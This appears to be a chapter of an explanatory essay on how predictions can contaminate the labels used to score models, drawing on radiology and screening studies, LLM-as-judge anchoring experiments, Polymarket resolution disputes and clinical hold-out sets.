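The knee experiment shows what can happen when blind experts find the task hard. The students labelled each of the 50 X-rays as arthritic or not, once with the classifier's help and once without, 28 days apart. Baltay and colleagues first scored the students' answers against the labels in a public archive. The classifier had learned from other images in the same archive, and the researchers had chosen the 50 X-rays so that it was right on 35.

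A radiologist and two radiologists in training then graded the images from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe arthritis). They did not see the archive's labels, the classifier's predictions, the students' answers or each other's grades. Grades of 2 and above counted as arthritis, while grade 1 was indeterminate. If the three grades did not all fall on the same side, the panel met to discuss the image. The panel's final grade was 1 for 23 of the 50 images.

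| Labels used for scoring | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Archive labels, 50 images | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Panel labels, 27 images | 78.4% | 80.8% |

Only the first gain was statistically significant. The higher accuracy in the second row doesn't mean much, because 21 of the 27 images showed arthritis, so answering "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%.

Much of this difference comes from which images were counted, so it doesn't clearly show that the blind panel exposed a false benefit. On the 27 images that the panel could settle, the archive's labels also gave a small gain that could be due to chance. The benefit was concentrated on the 23 images that the panel couldn't settle. The classifier moved students towards the archive's label on those images, which may only mean that it had learned how the archive labelled doubtful knees. When Baltay and colleagues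 kept all 50 images, the gain almost vanished if they counted the doubtful ones as healthy, and was still not significant if they counted them as arthritic.

The panel's own grades were not very reliable either. Before the discussion, the three readers' agreement had a kappa of 0.181, on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

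If two readers would agree on 30 of 100 knees by chance and actually agree on 43, kappa is 13/70, or about 0.19. The panel did better than this suggests in one respect, since 84% of its grades were within one step of each other. But one step can be the difference between a healthy knee and a doubtful one, or between a doubtful one and an arthritic one. Kappa was still only 0.381 on the simpler question of whether a knee was arthritic.

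The panel also gave higher grades than the archive on average. Baltay and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may have had a lower threshold for seeing arthritis, in which case the archive's labels were not wrong. Hiding the predictions made the panel's labels independent of the classifier, but it could not make the three panel members good at grading borderline knees.

Inaccurate blind labels can give a worse estimate of a model's accuracy than assisted ones. A model that is right on 90% of yes/no cases scores about 82% against the blind majority vote of the three readers in the majority example, which is 8 points too low. If the readers see the model's predictions and defer to them half the time, it scores about 94%, which is 4 points too high. Blind labels are still better for comparing models if the readers' errors are unrelated to the models' errors, because unrelated errors lower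 every good model's score in a similar way and leave the ranking intact.

### A second model as the independent reader

A second model is much cheaper than a panel, and a developer can blind it by leaving the first model's output out of its instructions. But two models can make the same mistakes even when neither sees the other's output. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The study used 441 samples from a system that checks whether companies' messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each sample as compliant, drifting away from the rules, or prohibited. A classifier built on Llama 3 had been right on 219 samples and wrong on 222.

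The researchers had GPT-4.1 label the samples again without seeing the classifier's answers. On the 222 samples that the classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time and repeated the classifier's wrong label 65.8% of the time. Across all 441 samples, the two models agreed on about 313. A developer who treated GPT-4.1 as a blind expert would have estimated the classifier's accuracy at 71%, but measured against the human labels it was only 50%. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, but probably not enough to explain a gap of 21 points.

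Showing the second model the first one's answer makes this worse. When the instructions for those 222 samples included the classifier's wrong label, GPT-4.1 corrected only 11.3% of the errors, about half as many as before, and repeated 81.5% of them. It therefore adopted the wrong label in about 46% of the cases where it would otherwise have given a different one, which is close to the rates for people in several of the earlier experiments. For the 219 samples that the classifier had got right, the researchers inserted a random wrong label, and GPT-4.1 adopted it in only about 8% of such cases. Those samples may have been clearer, and a random wrong label is usually less plausible than one produced by a classifier.

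Kapetanovic and colleagues found the same tendency in ratings. Eight models rated 20 short texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In some runs, the instructions described the text as a revised attempt and gave an earlier score below 4, which the researchers had picked at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings on average in those runs, by 0.03 to 0.71 points. The earlier score may not account for the whole drop, because the instructions also gave the number of the attempt.

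Warnings had mixed results on models, as they do on people. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to disregard any earlier scores and similar details. On the 219 samples, the inserted wrong labels then no longer reduced its average accuracy. On the 222 samples, they still cut the share of corrected errors from 29.7% to 22.5%. In a test on one of the rated texts, the warning didn't reduce the drop, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made it larger. Leaving out the earlier answer is more reliable, and with a model it takes no extra work.

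These results come from models that are now well behind the best. A current model might anchor less and share fewer errors with an old classifier, but it might share more errors with another current model, particularly one trained on similar data. A developer can check this on its blind sample by taking the cases where people disagreed with the first model and counting how often the second model, also working blind, gives the first model's answer. If people disagreed with the first model on 120 of 400 cases and the second model gives the same answer as the first on 80 of those 120, agreement between the two models on other cases is poor evidence that the first model is right.

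## Outside sources as labels, and whether they restore offline conditions

Some labels need no confirmer because they come from an outside source, such as a laboratory culture, a biopsy, a death register, a later cancer diagnosis, an official statistic or a court record. Like other labels, they meet the offline condition only if the record would have been the same had the model's output been different.

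Whether an outside source restores offline conditions depends on how cases get into its records. A death register contains almost every death, whatever a model predicted, but the stated cause is a doctor's opinion, and a doctor who has seen a sepsis alert may be more likely to write "sepsis". A doctor's opinion doesn't affect whether bacteria grow in a culture, but there is a result only if someone took a sample. If police watch people more closely because a model has flagged them, the courts will convict more of them, even if unflagged people commit just as many crimes. Statisticians publish an inflation figure every month regardless of the forecasts, but a central bank that acts on a forecast can change inflation itself.

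### Sputum cultures and readers of X-rays

*A systematic review of the diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-based computer programs* (Harris, Qi and colleagues, 2019) covers 53 studies of software that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The median AUROC was 0.88 in studies whose labels came from a person reading the X-ray, and 0.77 in studies whose labels came from a laboratory test on sputum, the mucus that patients cough up. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16) or to causes other than the labels, because most of the studies with human labels came from the software's developers, who often tested it on the same collections of X-rays they had trained it on.

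In *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis*, Gelaw, Kik and colleagues (2023) made a closer comparison by scoring the same programs against both kinds of label, using X-rays of migrants bound for the United States. Two radiologists reread the X-rays without seeing the programs' scores. The table gives the AUROC.

| Program | Against laboratory results (1,769 people) | Against blind radiologists (2,812 people) |
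|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| qXR | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CAD4TB | 0.71 | 0.87 |

CAD4TB came last against the laboratory results but tied for first against the radiologists. The radiologists never saw the scores, so deference can't explain this. A more likely reason is that an X-ray can look like tuberculosis without an active infection. The radiologists' label counted possible signs of old, healed tuberculosis as positive, so a program that gives high scores to old scars would match the radiologists' labels but not the culture results.

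The laboratory results are also incomplete, because clinics collected sputum only when the first radiologist to read the X-ray saw signs of tuberculosis or there was some other reason to suspect it. Of the 1,031 people whose X-rays did not suggest tuberculosis on rereading, 826 had no laboratory result, compared with 40 of the 1,781 whose X-rays did. This is verification bias, and it hides any infections that the first radiologist and the software both missed. Such infections do occur. *Development of an expert-annotated chest X-ray dataset to support AI validation* (2026) reports that 17% of the X-rays that experts found unremarkable came from people with tuberculosis, though its collection contains far more tuberculosis than a screening programme would. The missing results also explain part of the difference between the two columns, because the second column includes hundreds of mostly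 normal X-rays that are easy to score correctly.

The three programs still meet the offline condition despite the missing cultures, because they processed stored images and so could not affect who gave a sample. In two of the studies that Harris and colleagues reviewed, however, the software's score determined who had the laboratory test, and the reviewers concluded that nobody could assess the software's accuracy from the results. They also describe a setup where patients got a sensitive molecular test if the software scored their X-ray as abnormal, and otherwise only a smear, in which a technician looks for bacteria under a microscope. Among the migrants with confirmed tuberculosis, most of whom had no symptoms, only 30% had positive smears.

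Suppose 100 patients have tuberculosis and the software flags 50 of them at random. If the molecular test finds all 50, and smears find 15 of the other 50, the laboratory records 65 cases. The software flagged 50 of those 65, so its sensitivity appears to be 77% instead of 50%. As in the example of the random sepsis alerts, the measured sensitivity can be wrong even if every positive label is correct.

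### Biopsies and the women who never had one

A biopsy is about as decisive as a label can be, but few women in a screening programme have one. Without a biopsy, "no cancer" means only that no cancer was found. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 461,818 women, radiologists recalled 41.9 women per 1,000 for further tests, 10.4 per 1,000 had a biopsy, and 6.2 per 1,000 were found to have cancer.

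Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021), in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, reviewed 12 studies and judged the reference standard to be at high or unclear risk of bias in 11 of them. In the retrospective studies, researchers ran AI systems on old mammograms. The original radiologists had already decided who needed a biopsy, so their readings could influence the labels but the AI's output could not. The studies then used those same readings as the benchmark for the AI.

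Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 have cancer. Radiologists recall 60 of the 80, and biopsies confirm the disease. Researchers later run a model on the same images, and it flags 54 of those 60 cancers and 8 of the 20 that the radiologists missed. Over two years of follow-up, 10 of the 20 missed cancers cause symptoms, including 4 that the model had flagged.

| Cancers counted | Number | Model's sensitivity | Radiologists' sensitivity |
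|---|---|---|---|
| Found by biopsy after recall | 60 | 90% | 100% |
| Also found during follow-up | 70 | 83% | 86% |
| All cancers present | 80 | 78% | 75% |

Follow-up removes more than half of the overestimate for both. The radiologists still appear to be ahead, although the model found more cancers. The remaining ten cancers grow too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. The model flagged four of them, and all four count as false alarms in the study.

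Real follow-up can matter more than this. *The importance of early detection of calcifications associated with breast cancer* describes a Dutch screening region where 979 recalled women had cancer and another 413 women had an interval cancer, which is one found between screening rounds. Biopsies after recall would therefore have missed about 30% of the women with a recorded cancer. In seven of Freeman and colleagues' 12 studies, women with a negative screen had less than two years of follow-up. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (Waugh, Evans and colleagues, 2023) also counted cancers found at the next screening round, two years later. This catches some of the slow cancers, but longer follow-up also picks up more cancers that began after the mammogram, which no reader could have seen.

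Even unlimited follow-up would not reveal every cancer. Freeman and colleagues cite autopsy studies suggesting that about 4% of women die with breast cancer but not because of it. If the model flags such a cancer, the flag remains in the records as a false alarm unless someone takes a biopsy. A biopsy that confirms the cancer makes the flag count as a success, although the finding may be an overdiagnosis that leads only to needless treatment.

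Biased labels don't explain the review's main finding, that 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. In the largest comparison, the best system had a specificity of 88%, against 96.7% for the first radiologist at the same sensitivity, so it wrongly flagged about 9 more women in every 100. Missed cancers could explain only a small part of that difference, because far fewer than 9% of screened women have one. *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025), a review of 31 studies, found newer systems broadly comparable to radiologists, but several major studies still had incomplete follow-up for interval cancers.

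Freeman and colleagues expected prospective studies to avoid most of this bias, because women flagged by either the AI or a radiologist would have further tests. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also lets the AI's flags affect which cancers are recorded (the recording route). *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports such a study in Aberdeen, where routine screening found cancer in 106 of 10,889 women and AI support led to 11 more diagnoses. If the software had not flagged those 11 cancers, the women would probably have been recorded as having no cancer, at least for a while, and the misses would not have counted against the software. Its measured sensitivity is therefore still likely to be too high, even though the 11 new labels are correct.

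### A savings tracker with a wrong total

Forecasting platforms often name a resolution source in a question's rules, so that the resolver only has to look up the answer. In February 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US cost-cutting initiative, would cut at least $3 billion in diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) contracts by the end of the month. The rules, which Struct reproduces, named the DEI total on the website DOGE-tracker as the source.

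DOGE's own figures were unreliable. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DOGE claimed it saved $8 billion in one contract* (2025) reports that one contract made up almost half of the $16 billion in savings that DOGE had itemised. DOGE listed it at $8 billion, but it was recorded in a federal database at $8 million. The contract was for support services to a diversity office, so if the tracker counted it under DEI, that entry alone would have taken the total past $3 billion. DOGE corrected the entry, but CBS News found that the link offered as proof still led to the $8 billion figure. DOGE said it had always used $8 million in its calculations.

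According to a later Protos article, the tracker did show more than $3 billion in cuts, so the literal rules and the facts led to different answers. Protos' *DOGE lies break Polymarket prediction market* reported at the time that Polymarket cancelled the market because the underlying data had changed, resolved it 50-50 and promised to refund losses. The rules had a fallback if the tracker went offline permanently, but not if it was wrong.

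Only about $16,000 had changed hands, and nothing suggests that anyone altered the tracker to suit a forecast, so the label probably met the offline condition. But it was no use for measuring accuracy. If a researcher stored the result as 0.5, a forecast of 5% and a forecast of 95% would both get a Brier score of 0.2025. It would be better to leave the question out.

The source was not fully independent of the resolver either, because Polymarket ran the tracker itself. An outside audit might have been more reliable, but it would have come too late and might not have produced a total. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later found that DOGE had not provided enough information to verify how it calculated 96% of its reported grant savings.

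### Bettors who threatened a reporter

People who have bet on the answer can also pressure a source. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside the city of Beit Shemesh, injuring nobody. Polymarket users were betting on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The market's rules excluded intercepted missiles, so "No" could win if debris from an interception had caused the explosion.

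Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, describes what followed. Strangers asked him to change his report to say that the debris came from an interception. Someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree. One man offered a journalist he knew a share of his winnings if the journalist could persuade Fabian. A man calling himself Haim then threatened Fabian's life, mentioned his family and said that the report would cost him and others $900,000.

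The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report, confirms much of this from the messages. About $200,000 was at stake when the day ended, and bettors added $7 million while UMA voters debated the outcome, so most of the money arrived after the explosion. One report could be worth more than $1 million to a single trader.

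Fabian told the Post that he had considered making the change, because the detail hardly mattered to anyone else. He decided against it, partly because he expected more demands if he gave in, and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. The pressure failed here, but one case can't show how often such pressure succeeds. Fabian worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings.

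Requiring an official source would not have settled the matter quickly. A bettor pointed out that the Israeli military's daily report mentioned no missile strike, while Fabian said the military had confirmed the impact to him verbally. Under the rules, "No" also won if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, so the label depended on when a strike was confirmed as well as on whether it happened, as in the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale.

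A developer who scores a model against Polymarket's resolutions uses labels from markets where people have a reason to threaten reporters. This is true even if the model's own forecasts influenced no one and, because they were private and nobody bet on them, gave nobody such a reason.

### Which remedies close which routes

The table compares four remedies. "Closed" means that the prediction can no longer affect the label by that route.

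| Remedy | Judgment route | Recording route | Event route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind labelling | Closed, because readers can't defer to a prediction they can neither see nor infer. | Open, because a blind reader can't supply the result of a test that nobody ordered. | Open, because the reader sees the outcome only after people have acted on the prediction. |
| Adjudication | Closed only if the adjudicators are blind and also review cases on which the first readers agreed. | Open, because the panel works from the same file, with the same tests missing. | Open, because a panel can only guess how a treated patient would have fared untreated. |
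| Outside source | Closed if the people who produce the record don't know the prediction. | Closed if the source covers every case, as a death register does, but open if the prediction affects who gets tested. | Open, because an accurate register still includes deaths that the prediction helped to cause and omits those it prevented. |
| Answers fixed before the prediction | Closed, because nobody can revise the answer after seeing the prediction. | Closed for this model, although an earlier model or a doctor may have decided which cases got tested. | Closed, because the event is already over. |

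Fixed answers close all three routes, but they require old cases. They can't show how a model performs on this year's patients, and a language model may have learned the answers to old forecasting questions during training.

A silent trial gives similar protection on new cases until a hospital starts using the predictions. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*, ran screening software silently for eight months alongside the usual two readers in South Birmingham. The readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer, and the software could not have prompted any of those recalls.

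From then on, the direct way to address the event route is to withhold predictions from some patients. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) call these patients a hold-out set in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Patients in the set can still receive the same treatments as everyone else, and the developer retrains or tests the model only on their outcomes.

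One of their examples is QRISK3, which estimates a person's risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe statins, which lower the risk. Suppose a group of similar people would each have a 20% risk if their doctors saw no score, and the treatment prompted by the score cuts this to 15%. A model retrained on accurate hospital records would estimate their risk at 15%. Doctors might then treat similar people less, even though only treatment had lowered the risk. If the developer withheld the scores of 1,000 of these people, chosen at random, about 200 would develop the disease. An estimate based on those 1,000 people would be about 20%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

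Withholding the scores raises an ethical problem, because about 50 of those 1,000 people would develop a disease they would have avoided if their doctors had seen the scores. Chislett and colleagues reply that without a hold-out set the scores will become less accurate for everyone, and they argue that most clinical models will need one. But the people in the hold-out set bear the risk, mainly for the benefit of future patients.

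How the developer chooses the hold-out set affects who bears that risk and whether they agreed to it. A simple random sample represents the population best, but asking for consent would probably make it less representative, because people who agree tend to differ from those who refuse. Using only volunteers respects people's choices but introduces that bias. Withholding scores from whole hospitals or regions would let each doctor treat all patients alike, but patients' care would then depend on where they live. Chislett and colleagues accept that, for some outcomes, the danger could be too great even with volunteers.

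Forecasters usually can't withhold a prediction from part of the world, because each ceasefire or election happens only once. They can keep the forecast secret until the question resolves, but then nobody can act on a warning that a ceasefire is about to fail.
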